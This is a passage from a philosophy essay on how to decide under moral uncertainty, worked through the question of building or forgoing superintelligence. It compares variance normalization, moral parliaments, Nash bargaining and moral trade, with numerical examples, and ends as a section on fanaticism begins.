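Some common-sense views are unbounded. On the view from the previous section, extra happiness has diminishing value but suffering always counts in full, so the case against a mixed future keeps growing with its size. Suppose this view agrees with classical utilitarianism about small amounts of happiness and about all suffering. In a very large future, happiness hardly counts on this view, and someone who divides their credence between the two views acts as if suffering had a weight of 1/(1 − *q*), where *q* is now their credence in the diminishing-value view. With R at 80, they should forgo superintelligence only if that credence is above about 99 percent. Someone certain of the diminishing-value view would reject the same future, but someone with a 2 percent credence in classical utilitarianism would build superintelligence.

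## Variance normalization: giving each theory an equal say

If Ben decides that there is no fact about whether his two theories agree on happiness or on suffering, he still has to choose. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, suggest a method that doesn't start from a shared unit. Ben rescales each theory's values so that both sets have the same variance, then averages them, weighting each theory by his credence in it. This is meant to give theories with equal credence equal influence on his choice.

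The measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Ben takes three steps:

1. For each theory, he finds the mean value of the options and subtracts it from each option's value.
2. He divides the results by that theory's standard deviation.
3. He multiplies each result by his credence in the theory and adds up the total for each option.

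The numbers he has after the second step are z-scores, which statisticians often use to compare quantities that have no common unit.

### The example, step by step

Suppose first that the only options are building superintelligence now and forgoing it. Classical utilitarianism assigns them values of 90 and 0. The mean is 45 and both values are 45 away from it, so the z-scores are +1 and −1. The view that weighs suffering 1,000 to 1 assigns them −9,900 and 0, which become −1 and +1. If *q* is Ben's credence in the weighted view, building now has a credence-weighted score of (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, and forgoing has the opposite score. Building scores higher if *q* is below 50 percent. With only two options, the method always favors the one supported by more credence.

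The third option changes this. Classical utilitarianism now gives 90, 79 and 0, with a mean of 56.3 and a standard deviation of 40.1. The weighted view gives −9,900, −920 and 0, with a mean of about −3,607 and a standard deviation of about 4,466.

| Option | Classical utilitarianism | Suffering weighed 1,000 to 1 | Average at 50% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.84 | −1.41 | −0.28 |
| Build later with safeguards | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
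| Forgo | −1.41 | 0.81 | −0.30 |

Waiting for safeguards lowers value by 0.274 on the classical scale and raises it by 2.011 on the other, so Ben should wait when 2.011*q* is more than 0.274(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above about 12 percent. Forgoing superintelligence, compared with building it later with safeguards, lowers value by 1.971 on the classical scale and raises it by only 0.206 on the other, so *q* must be above about 91 percent to justify it. If *q* is between about 12 and 91 percent, he should build later with safeguards.

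The rescaling implies an exchange rate, even though Ben never chose one. It sets 40.1 units on the classical scale equal to 4,466 on the weighted scale. Happiness then counts for about 1/111 as much on the weighted view as on classical utilitarianism, and suffering is about 9 times as bad. This exchange rate lies between the two matches in the previous section.

A larger weight makes little difference. The threshold for forgoing is about 98 percent at a *w* of 100 and 90 percent at a *w* of 10,000. It is also 90 percent for an absolute view, on which only suffering counts.

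### Why variance?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for equalizing variance. The first is that a theory that values every option equally can't affect any decision, so it has no say, and we can measure another theory's say by its distance from such uniform theories. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with one option's value on each axis. The uniform theories form a diagonal line, and a theory's distance from that line is proportional to its standard deviation. The same is true with more options, so giving theories an equal say means giving them equal variance.

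This assumes we measure distance in a straight line. If we instead added up the distances along each axis, we would equalize the options' average distance from the median option. If we used only the largest of those distances, we would equalize the gap between the best and worst options. Straight-line distance has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it isn't obviously the right choice.

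Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person divides their credence, and we add a tiny amount to one theory. This occasionally changes the decision, which improves it on average by that theory's own standards. Given some assumptions about our ignorance, they prove that only variance normalization makes this average improvement equal for every theory. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, the proof leads to equalizing the average difference between pairs of options instead.

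Variance is the only measure of spread that both arguments support. That is a decent reason to prefer it to the others, though neither argument shows that theories should have an equal say.

The best-known alternative is the philosopher Ted Lockhart's rule, which makes the best option equally good on every theory and the worst equally bad. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of cases like this one. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be worse than ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family with a lie. Applied across all possible decisions, Lockhart's rule makes the lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not tell it, even if her credence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001 percent. Because the rule depends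 only on the two extremes, it gives too much influence to any theory that puts nearly every act at one extreme or the other.

Another possible rule equalizes the gap between each theory's best option and its average one. For no good reason, it would give more influence to a theory on which most options are fine and a few are horrific than to its mirror image, on which most are poor and a few are wonderful. Many suffering-focused views resemble the first theory, so the rule would tend to favor them.

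In the three-option example, Ben's choice among these measures hardly matters, because all of them put the thresholds at about 12 percent and 90 or 91 percent.

The Borda rule gives a very different answer. It scores an option by the number of options it beats on a theory, minus the number that beat it. Both of Ben's theories rank building later with safeguards second, so its score is always zero. Building now wins if *q* is below 50 percent, forgoing wins if *q* is above 50 percent, and building later can at best tie. The score doesn't reflect how little value building later loses on one theory or how much harm it prevents on the other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the Borda rule only for theories that rank options but don't measure how far apart they are.

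### How the list of options changes the verdict

A serious weakness of the method is that the spread of a theory's values depends on which options Ben counts. Suppose someone proposes a reckless race to superintelligence that would add 90 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Both theories rank it last. Or suppose someone proposes a ban on all computers, which would destroy 500 units of happiness and prevent no suffering. Both theories rank it below forgoing superintelligence. Neither proposal could win, but including either one greatly affects which of the original options wins.

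| Options on the list | Build now wins | Build later wins | Forgo wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | Below 12% | 12% to 91% | Above 91% |
| With the reckless race | Below 53% | 53% to 99% | Above 99% |
| With the ban on computers | Below 2% | 2% to 59% | Above 59% |

The race is so bad on the weighted view that including it greatly increases that view's standard deviation. Dividing by the larger number shrinks the differences between the other options, so the view has less influence over the choice between them. Including the ban on computers does the same to classical utilitarianism. With a credence of 30 percent, Ben would switch from waiting for safeguards to building now if the race were added to the options, even though nobody should want it. Adding the ban would move him from safeguards to relinquishment if his credence were 75 percent.

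Removing an option that Ben would not have chosen can also change the result. At a credence of 70 percent, he should build later with safeguards if all three options are available. If a law then made building now impossible, only two options would remain, and he should choose the one favored by the more credible theory, which is to forgo superintelligence permanently.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their version of the method has this feature and aren't sure how serious it is. They point out that such rules encourage tactical voting in elections, but that a moral theory can't misreport its ranking. That is true, but the advice Ben gets is hard to accept even without any misreporting.

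A related problem is that the variance depends on how finely we divide the options. If Ben counted forgoing by treaty and forgoing through national laws as two options, the threshold for forgoing would fall from 91 to 89 percent. MacAskill and colleagues answer this problem by weighting each option by its share of the space of possibilities, so that splitting an option also splits its weight and changes nothing else.

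Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this doesn't help when someone adds a new option exactly as good as an old one, because the two together then get more weight than the old one had. He also agrees with a reviewer, Pivato, that the weights are an ad hoc addition. In this example, though, the weights matter much less than which options are listed. Even if building now had 80 percent of the weight and the other two options had 10 percent each, the thresholds would be 15 and 92 percent.

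### One decision or all possible decisions

So far Ben has used the narrow version of the method, which measures each theory's spread across only the options in front of him. In the broad version, he would rescale each theory once, using its spread across all the decisions he might ever face. MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version in their article with Cotton-Barratt, but tentatively prefer the narrow one in their book with Bykvist.

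The article's first objection to narrow methods is that their recommendations can be circular. Suppose someone has 40 percent credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30 percent in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30 percent in one that ranks B above A above C. When there are only two options, all narrow methods favor the one ranked higher by theories with more total credence. Under these methods, this person should therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

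The second complaint is that a narrow method treats every decision as equally important on every theory. A small lie may hardly matter to a utilitarian but matter a great deal to a Kantian. The broad version can allow for this difference because it doesn't rescale the theories separately for each decision.

The book gives two main reasons for preferring the narrow version. First, it copes better with theories on which many options can't be compared at all. Second, nobody could carry out the broad calculation, because nobody knows how an option compares with all conceivable options. The article accepts this practical point, but aims to define what makes a choice correct, whether or not people can work it out.

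For a rough idea of what the broad version implies for Ben, suppose that happiness and suffering vary equally and independently across all possible decisions. The standard deviation is then about 1.4 on classical utilitarianism for every 1,000 on the weighted view. Normalizing therefore makes suffering only about 1.4 times as bad on the weighted view as on classical utilitarianism, which is close to matching the theories on suffering. Ben should forgo superintelligence above a credence of 87 percent if the only alternative is building now, and above 98 percent if he could also build later. If happiness varies ten times as much as suffering, these figures fall to 47 and 90 percent. So absurd proposals on the agenda don't affect the broad version, but its results depend on a guess about how happiness and suffering vary across all possible decisions.

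### Theories with no finite variance

The broad version also has trouble with theories like classical utilitarianism, which set no limit on how good or bad an option can be. Their variance may be infinite, and dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave them with no influence.

Weighting the options can sometimes keep the variance finite. For example, each option in an endless list might have twice as much at stake as the one before. The variance is then infinite if each option has half the weight of the previous one, but finite if each has a tenth. MacAskill and colleagues see the ability to handle many unbounded theories this way as an advantage of their method.

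The difficulty is deciding where the weights come from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using a person's fundamental prior, the credences they would have before learning anything about the world. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what Ben should do now depends on such priors. That dependence would be especially strange for superintelligence, because the decision could depend on how quickly his prior credences shrink as the imagined futures get larger.

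No single number can represent a lexical view, on which some suffering always takes priority over happiness. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that we could treat absolutist theories, such as one that forbids all lying, only as rankings. We would then give each ranking Borda scores and rescale them to have the same variance as the other theories' values. If we treat a strict lexical view this way, its Borda scores for building now, building later and forgoing are −2, 0 and 2. Ben should then forgo superintelligence if his credence in the view is above 62 percent.

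But the ranking treats the step from 10 units of suffering to 1 as no larger than the step from 1 to 0. A strict lexical view distinguishes between those steps, since it compares amounts of suffering before anything else. If we rescale the amounts of suffering instead, Ben needs a credence of 90 percent, as he does for the absolute view. That figure seems better because it uses more of the information in the view.

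### Ignoring what is at stake

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, accepts that variance normalization keeps theories with extreme stakes from dominating a decision, but thinks its drawbacks outweigh this benefit. He imagines someone evenly split between Peter Singer's view that we have very demanding duties to help others and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. This person should surely put far more effort into helping others than into bowling, but variance normalization gives the two views equal influence.

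The choice about superintelligence can produce an even stranger result. Suppose Ben's second theory gives suffering a weight of 10.1, and the only options are building now and forgoing. Building is then worth 100 − 101, or −1, on the second theory and 90 on classical utilitarianism. After rescaling, it is worth −1 on the second theory and +1 on classical utilitarianism. Under this method, Ben should forgo superintelligence if he is 51 percent confident in the second theory, even though that theory counts building as very slightly bad and classical utilitarianism counts it as an enormous benefit. If he matched the theories on happiness or on suffering, he would need a credence of about 99 percent or more. Variance normalization lowers the threshold to 50 percent only by making happiness 90 times as valuable on the second theory as on the first, and suffering about 900 times as bad, which no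 argument for giving suffering extra weight supports.

How damaging this is depends on what the method is for. In their article, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three possible aims but don't choose between them. We might use the method to find out how theories really compare, to deliberately override the real comparison so that no theory has too much influence, or to decide fairly when there is no real comparison.

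In their book, MacAskill and colleagues argue against the first aim with the example of two utilitarians, one who counts only humans and one who also counts animals. It seems obvious that the two can agree on the value of a human life. Suppose the options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with the same 100 humans plus 800 animals, each of whose lives the second utilitarian values at half a human life. Equalizing the variance of the two views would make a human life worth only about 22 percent as much on the second view as on the first.

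Another of their examples is Meursault, who stops believing first that art matters, then that other people matter, and finally that his own happiness matters. He would naturally think that less was at stake after each loss. If equalizing variance gave the true comparison, each loss would instead make his remaining concerns more important, until he lost the last one and nothing mattered.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend variance normalization only when theories specify how large the differences between options are but there is no fact about how those differences compare across theories. When there is such a fact, they recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness directly. This is a good reply to Baker's example, where the comparison seems clear. It also applies to the weight of 10.1, because both natural ways of matching the theories give nearly the same answer. With a weight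 of 1,000, they give very different answers, so Ben has a much better case for using variance normalization.

The second aim is harder to defend. Someone who knows that much more is at stake on one theory needs a good reason to ignore the difference. Fairness to theories is a weak one because, as MacAskill and colleagues say, a theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can.

Leicht (2023) proposes a compromise in which each theory has the same total choiceworthiness to spread over the options, as voters in some elections divide a fixed number of votes among candidates. The gap between a theory's best and worst options can still vary, which is meant to preserve some sensitivity to stakes.

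### Plans that every theory counts as worse

Gustafsson's main objection is that narrow variance normalization can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they find credible. Suppose Ben is evenly split between his two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise his credence in one of them to 60 percent, but not which one. He will then have to choose between a bold plan and a compromise. The bold plan is worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. The compromise is worth 4 on both. The two theories needn't share a unit, because we will compare values only within each theory.

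Since there will be only two options, Ben will follow the more credible theory under this method and choose that theory's bold plan. If classical utilitarianism is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of supporting it and a 40 percent chance of supporting the rival, so the method's expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always choosing the compromise is worth 4. The figures are the same if the weighted view is true. Ben can therefore know in advance that his method does worse in expectation than the compromise, whichever theory is right.

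His options depend on which theory the argument supports, which may seem contrived. Gustafsson gives a longer example without this dependence. If the argument again raises one credence to 60 percent, the method's plan is worth 5.3 on each theory and the alternative is worth 6.

Ben could avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it. But he would then have to ignore the new argument, and Gustafsson doubts that a conscientious person would do that. Gustafsson also sees no reason to give the moment when Ben made the plan special authority over what he does later.

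A better reply is to adopt the broad version. Gustafsson's examples work because the method rescales the theories at each choice, so the exchange rate between them keeps changing. He accepts that a person who maximizes expected value with a constant exchange rate will never follow a plan that is worse on every theory. The broad version keeps the rate constant, as long as the weights on possible decisions don't change. He objects that these weights are arbitrary.

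Gustafsson thinks even an arbitrary rate may be better than none, provided the person keeps to it. Ben could calculate one from the original three options and keep using it. He would then need a credence of 91 percent to prefer forgoing superintelligence to building it with safeguards, whether or not building now was still possible. But if the ban on computers had been among the options when he calculated the rate, he would need only 59 percent.

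## Moral parliaments and bargaining between views

Most of Ben's trouble so far has come from the exchange rate between his two theories. In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates for each theory bargain and vote, so he doesn't need an exchange rate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, illustrated the idea with a person who has 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would usually get their way, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence over everyday matters in return for what they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it left some details open.

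### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

Suppose Ben has 40 percent credence in the view that weighs suffering 1,000 to 1. A parliament of 100 delegates then has 60 for classical utilitarianism and 40 for the weighted view. If the option with the most votes won, the 60 would vote to build superintelligence now and have no reason to listen to the other 40.

Bostrom's solution is to imagine that the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote and, before voting, can make deals, trade support on different issues and propose new options. Without a deal, the lottery would give a 60 percent chance of building now and a 40 percent chance of forgoing superintelligence. Its expected value is 54 for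 the classical utilitarians and −5,940 on the weighted view. Building later with safeguards is worth more on both views (79 and −920, respectively), so all 100 delegates should vote for it.

Newberry and Ord have Ben take the option with the most votes, because a real lottery could pick one that almost nobody supported. His delegates still believe that a lottery will decide. Real politicians would soon notice that it never does, but Ben's delegates are imaginary, so he can decide what they believe.

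Each side accepts a compromise that gives it a larger share of what it wants than its share of the seats. Building later gives the classical utilitarians 79 of the 90 units they could gain, or 88 percent, and prevents 91 percent of the harm that the other side fears. So the classical utilitarians refuse only if they have more than 88 percent of the seats, and the other side refuses only if it has more than 91 percent. Both sides therefore prefer safeguards to the lottery if Ben's credence in the weighted view is between about 12 and 91 percent.

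Newberry and Ord also think a parliament is better at finding compromises than expected choiceworthiness, which tends to favor an option that one theory ranks best. This advantage has limits. Suppose the safeguards were so poor that building later gave each side only 40 percent of what it wanted. No credence or exchange rate would give that option the highest expected choiceworthiness, and Newberry and Ord think some versions of the parliament could still choose it. But if each side had 50 seats, delegates who believed a lottery would decide the outcome would reject the compromise unless they disliked gambling, because they could expect 50 percent without a deal.

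### Nash bargaining

Often several deals would be better for everyone, and the parliamentary model doesn't specify which one the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill this gap with a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. The delegates choose the option *a* that makes this product as large as possible:

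(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ.

Here *u*₁(*a*) is the value of option *a* on theory 1, *p*₁ is the credence in that theory, and *d*₁ is the value on that theory of the disagreement point, the outcome if the delegates reach no deal. Each bracket is the gain from the deal on one theory. The delegates consider only deals at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory, and a deal can be a lottery between options.

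The formula's big advantage for Ben is that it no longer matters whether his theories agree about happiness or about suffering. If he divides every score on the weighted view by 1,000, the products for all the options shrink by the same factor, so the same option wins. When he maximized expected choiceworthiness, that choice moved the threshold for forgoing from 7.9 to 98.8 percent.

But now he has to choose a disagreement point. In a real negotiation, this is whatever would happen if the talks failed, but talks between imaginary delegates have no such outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several possibilities, including doing nothing and a lottery in which each theory's favorite option wins with a probability equal to Ben's credence in that theory. The table shows how much the choice matters in the three-option example.

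| What happens without a deal | Classical utilitarian value | Value on the weighted view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | −9,900 | Build now, at any credence below 100% |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | Forgo, at any credence above 0% |
| Lottery, at 50% credence | 45 | −4,950 | Build later with safeguards |

If humanity will build superintelligence now unless the delegates reach a deal, the classical utilitarian delegates already have the option they like best, so no deal can make both sides better off. Ben should then build now even if he is 99 percent confident in the weighted view. If the default is to forgo superintelligence, the delegates for the weighted view have nothing to gain from a deal, and a credence of 1 percent in their view is enough to veto building it.

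It is also unclear which of them counts as doing nothing. If humanity does nothing, nobody builds superintelligence, but if Ben does nothing, the companies trying to build it carry on.

The lottery is more attractive because it favors neither side. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use it for choices between indivisible options. In one example, flooding threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can block one shaft, which saves all the animals in it but lets the others drown, or block neither and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You are evenly split between a view on which the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. A coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second, while blocking neither is worth 18 and 9. The delegates should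 therefore agree to block neither, although neither view ranks that option first.

Even when safeguards are better than the default for both sides, the delegates may agree on something else. If Ben has 15 percent credence in the weighted view, the lottery is worth 76.5 to the classical utilitarians, and safeguards are worth only slightly more. The formula then selects a deal with about a one-in-three chance of safeguards and a two-in-three chance of building now, which gives the classical utilitarians more of the gains. If Ben always takes the most likely option in a deal, he should build later with safeguards when his credence is between about 20 and 82 percent. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the exponents, which makes sense here because the lottery already reflects his credences. Without them, the range is about 11 to 92 percent.

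### Options that nobody would choose

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a disagreement point that assigns each theory the worst available result by its own standards, even if no single option is worst on all of them. For Ben, these values are 0 on classical utilitarianism and −9,900 on the weighted view. The formula then recommends choosing safeguards with probability 1 at credences between about 12 and 91 percent.

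This default is sensitive to bad proposals. Suppose someone suggests the reckless race from the previous section, which both theories rank last. Including it makes the worst result on the weighted view about ten times worse. Compared with that result, building now is already a large gain for the weighted view's delegates, so the formula gives them less of what they want. The formula now recommends safeguards for certain only if Ben's credence is above about 58 percent.

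Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than some other option on at least one theory and no better on the rest. This removes the race and restores the original thresholds. They point out that the same fix works for methods that use variance to give theories equal influence, so it would also stop the race and the ban on computers from affecting Ben's choice under those methods. With the lottery as the default, he doesn't need the fix, since no delegate would vote for either proposal.

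But as with variance normalization, a law against building now could move Ben from safeguards to relinquishment. At a credence of 70 percent, the delegates for the weighted view accept safeguards only because the alternative is a 30 percent chance of building now. If the law removes that risk, they can use their majority to get relinquishment. Threats work this way in real bargaining, but it is odd for one person to reason like this.

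### Dividing a budget and dividing a ban

Bargaining seems most natural when there is something to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split their donation in proportion to their credence in the views that favor each one. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The representatives can spend their shares separately or make contracts with each other.

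Contracts matter when separate spending would be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Her utilitarian representative wants to fund fertility treatment, and her anti-natalist representative wants to fund contraception. If each spends half of her money, the two programs cancel out. Both think bed nets that protect children from malaria would do some good, though less than their favorite programs. They should therefore agree to spend all of Jane's money on bed nets.

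Campaigns over superintelligence could be just as wasteful. If Ben gave half his money to a campaign to build it as soon as possible and half to a campaign to ban it permanently, he might achieve nothing. Research on preventing the worst outcomes would probably be better by the standards of both his theories. He could also divide that budget in many ways between general work on AI safety and work on the particular failures that could cause extreme suffering.

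A permanent ban is much harder to divide. If governments enforced it in half the world, companies could build superintelligence in the other half, so the delegates for the weighted view might get hardly any of the protection they wanted. A ban with an expiry date would only delay superintelligence. The only obvious way to give each side its proportional share is a lottery, with a 40 percent chance of a ban if Ben has 40 percent credence in the weighted view.

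Few people would want to settle humanity's future by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about using one when a person is 90 percent sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One finds it plausible to push him with a probability of 10 percent, while another finds this "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer the alternative of taking the option with the highest probability. Ben would then choose between building now and forgoing by following whichever theory he finds more likely, however much is at stake according to the other.

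Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar worry about budgets. Under their formula, splitting a donation evenly between two causes is as good as tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner, if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Most people who want to split their donations would hate to toss the coin. This suggests that they want something safer than the formula provides, since it depends only on each theory's average gain.

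### What the delegates could trade

Delegates can also compromise by trading one issue for another, as in the three-option example. The delegates for the weighted view care much more about getting safeguards than about going on to a ban, while the classical utilitarians mind a ban much more than they mind safeguards. So it makes sense for the classical utilitarians to accept safeguards in exchange for the others giving up the ban.

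If the agenda were longer, the delegates for the weighted view could ask for legal protection for digital minds, a ban on simulations that contain suffering, and funding for s-risk research. In return, they could support work on preventing pandemics, which matters a great deal to people who want humanity to have a long future. Each side would give up less in these trades than it would by conceding on whether superintelligence should ever exist.

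How much the delegates gain depends on whether Ben lets them discuss the issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. On the utilitarian view, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and giving the money to preventing extinction is much better than giving it to homeless people. On the common-sense view, giving it to homeless people is slightly better, but killing the one is much worse than letting two die.

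| Jenny's choice | Total utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction prevention | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction prevention | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, the delegates agree to let two die and fund extinction prevention, which is worth 9 on each view. If she considers them separately, neither side has anything to trade, and the formula gives a coin toss for each decision. The two coin tosses are worth 0 on average on each view, which is 9 less than the joint agreement.

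Nobody can plan a whole life in advance, so considering every decision at once isn't a workable remedy. Newberry and Ord see this as a dilemma between inconsistent small decisions and one decision too complex to make. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose an agenda containing every plan the person can decide on now. This is sensible for Jenny, who can easily choose between four combinations. It helps less with superintelligence, because many of the best trades involve promises about what people will do decades later. Ben can decide to support rules for digital minds, but not whether future governments will keep them.

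### Trade between real people

Anna is certain of her view, so she has no use for a moral parliament. But she has a separate reason to compromise, because she shares the world with people who disagree with her. Ord calls it moral trade when people with different moral views cooperate so that each gets a better result by their own standards. For example, a suffering-focused donor and a classical utilitarian donor could stop funding opposing campaigns and jointly pay for safeguards, without either having to doubt their own view.

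Gloor considers cooperation an even stronger reason for compromise than moral uncertainty. He recommends giving extra weight to projects that do good by the standards of other widely held views, and less to those that do harm by the same standards. In his view, suffering-focused people shouldn't try to make human extinction more likely, even if their values seem to favor it. In return, people who want humanity to survive and spread through space should offset some of the added risk by supporting work on s-risks. He thinks AI policy and work on preventing the worst failures of AI systems are especially good candidates for cooperation, since most views favor both.

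Gloor applies the same thinking to disagreements about facts. Suppose two people both give suffering a weight of 10, but one is optimistic about the future and the other is pessimistic. In the terms used earlier, they agree about *w* and disagree about R. If they can't persuade each other, he thinks it would be a bad idea for either to sabotage the other's work. Neither can be sure their forecast is right, and both would lose from a fight.

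In real negotiations, unlike imaginary ones, bargaining strength depends on money, votes and control of technology, and a plausible view with few supporters may get nothing. The default is also a matter of fact. If companies will build superintelligence soon unless someone stops them, and their supporters want them to, suffering-focused people are in the same weak position as the delegates who face building now as the default. They need to offer something on another issue or make a ban likely enough that the other side has a reason to negotiate.

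Trade also requires trust. A company could promise expensive safeguards to win support and abandon them when a competitor got ahead. Suffering-focused people would then have given up their campaign for a ban and received nothing. Ben's imaginary delegates never face this problem, but for real groups the case for trade depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce the deal.

### What happens when the voting rule changes

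The research organization Rethink Priorities has turned the parliament into an online tool, the Moral Parliament Tool, which divides money between 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Users choose the delegates, each of whom represents a worldview. A worldview consists of ratings from 0 to 1 for how much different things matter, grouped under five headings:

- who benefits, such as humans, other mammals or invertebrates
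- whether they are alive now, will exist soon or might exist in the distant future
- whether the project creates good things or prevents bad ones
- what makes a life or a situation good, such as pleasure, flourishing or justice
- how much risk is acceptable.

Each project has a matching profile, a scale, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or succeeding beyond expectations. The scale is how much good the project would do if it succeeded and the user cared about all its effects. The tool combines the two profiles to score each project on each worldview. The user then picks a decision method, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining, or approval voting, which favors allocations that many worldviews find acceptable.

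One published run covers the Cassandra Fund, a project that raises public awareness of existential threats to help pass safety laws. With equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the fund does poorly under all three methods. If its scale is ten times larger, it does well under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but still poorly under approval voting. This matters for superintelligence because estimates of the future's size vary by far more than a factor of ten.

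Another run models the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. In a 2019 survey of the community, about two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians, and a quarter of those leaned toward negative utilitarianism. Rethink Priorities set up the parliament to match these figures, so about one delegate in six was a negative utilitarian. The delegates considered nine projects on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

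| Method | What it favored |
|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest worldview | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI projects |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes |
| Moral marketplace | The widest mix of causes |
| Nash bargaining | The widest mix of causes |

The delegates and projects were the same every time, so the differences come entirely from the method. The results are based on the assumption that extra money for a project does less and less good, which favors splitting money between projects, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without it.

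We learn little from the runs about suffering-focused views. Rethink Priorities mentions that an arts charity with a large enough scale ranks first under almost every worldview, with the exception of negative utilitarianism. We would expect this, since art mostly adds good things to the world. The tool also divides money between projects, which makes compromise much easier than it would be with a permanent ban.

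### Does the parliament settle anything?

A parliament can produce almost any answer if Ben is free to choose its rules. Newberry and Ord show that several rival methods can be seen as parliaments with particular rules. If the largest party has absolute power, Ben follows the theory he finds most likely. If delegates score every option honestly and the highest total wins, he maximizes expected choiceworthiness, which again requires an exchange rate to put the scores on a common scale. Newberry and Ord concede that finding the right rules may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

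This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise threshold. In the example, the credence Ben needs to forgo superintelligence can be close to zero or close to one, depending on the default. Still, some defaults are easier to defend than others. A default that gives one side a veto defeats the purpose of the parliament, and the lottery avoids this without favoring either theory.

How theories are counted is less of a problem for the parliament. If Ben splits classical utilitarianism into ten nearly identical versions, the same number of delegates vote the same way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has this feature too, because the exponents for identical theories add up to the original exponent. Without the exponents, splitting a theory can change the deal. At a credence of 20 percent in the weighted view, with the lottery as the default, the deal includes a 93 percent chance of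 safeguards. If two identical representatives share the classical utilitarian credence, the chance falls to 69 percent. Anyone who leaves out the exponents therefore needs a rule for when two theories count as one.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one form of expected choiceworthiness. They softened this in the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, judging bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse. The best argument for bargaining is that a theory can't gain influence by multiplying all its values by a million, because this changes nothing in the bargaining formula and doesn't give the theory extra delegates.

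But a theory that Ben hardly believes can still decide the outcome if the default is bad enough for its opponents. Suppose that building now and forgoing are the only options, and that failing to agree would lead to a war. The war would be worth −100,000 on classical utilitarianism, because it would destroy a vast amount of happiness, but only −10,000 on the weighted view, because it would also prevent some suffering. On the weighted view, the war is barely worse than building now, so its delegates can risk letting the talks fail, while the classical utilitarians would accept almost any deal to avoid war. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, Ben should then forgo superintelligence if his credence in the weighted view is above about 0.09 percent.

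## Fanaticism: when a small credence or a small probability decides

A credence of 0.09 percent can make Ben forgo superintelligence if he uses a moral parliament with a bad enough default. If he maximizes expected choiceworthiness, a far smaller credence can be enough. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of enormous stakes decide what to do, and Ben and Anna face different forms of it.

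Ben could be 99.9999 percent sure of classical utilitarianism and still forgo superintelligence because of a moral view he hardly believes. Anna has no moral doubts, but she might forgo it because of a one-in-a-billion chance that it would fill the galaxy with suffering. Ben's problem comes from a tiny credence in a theory and Anna's from a tiny probability of an outcome, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

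### A tiny credence in a steep view

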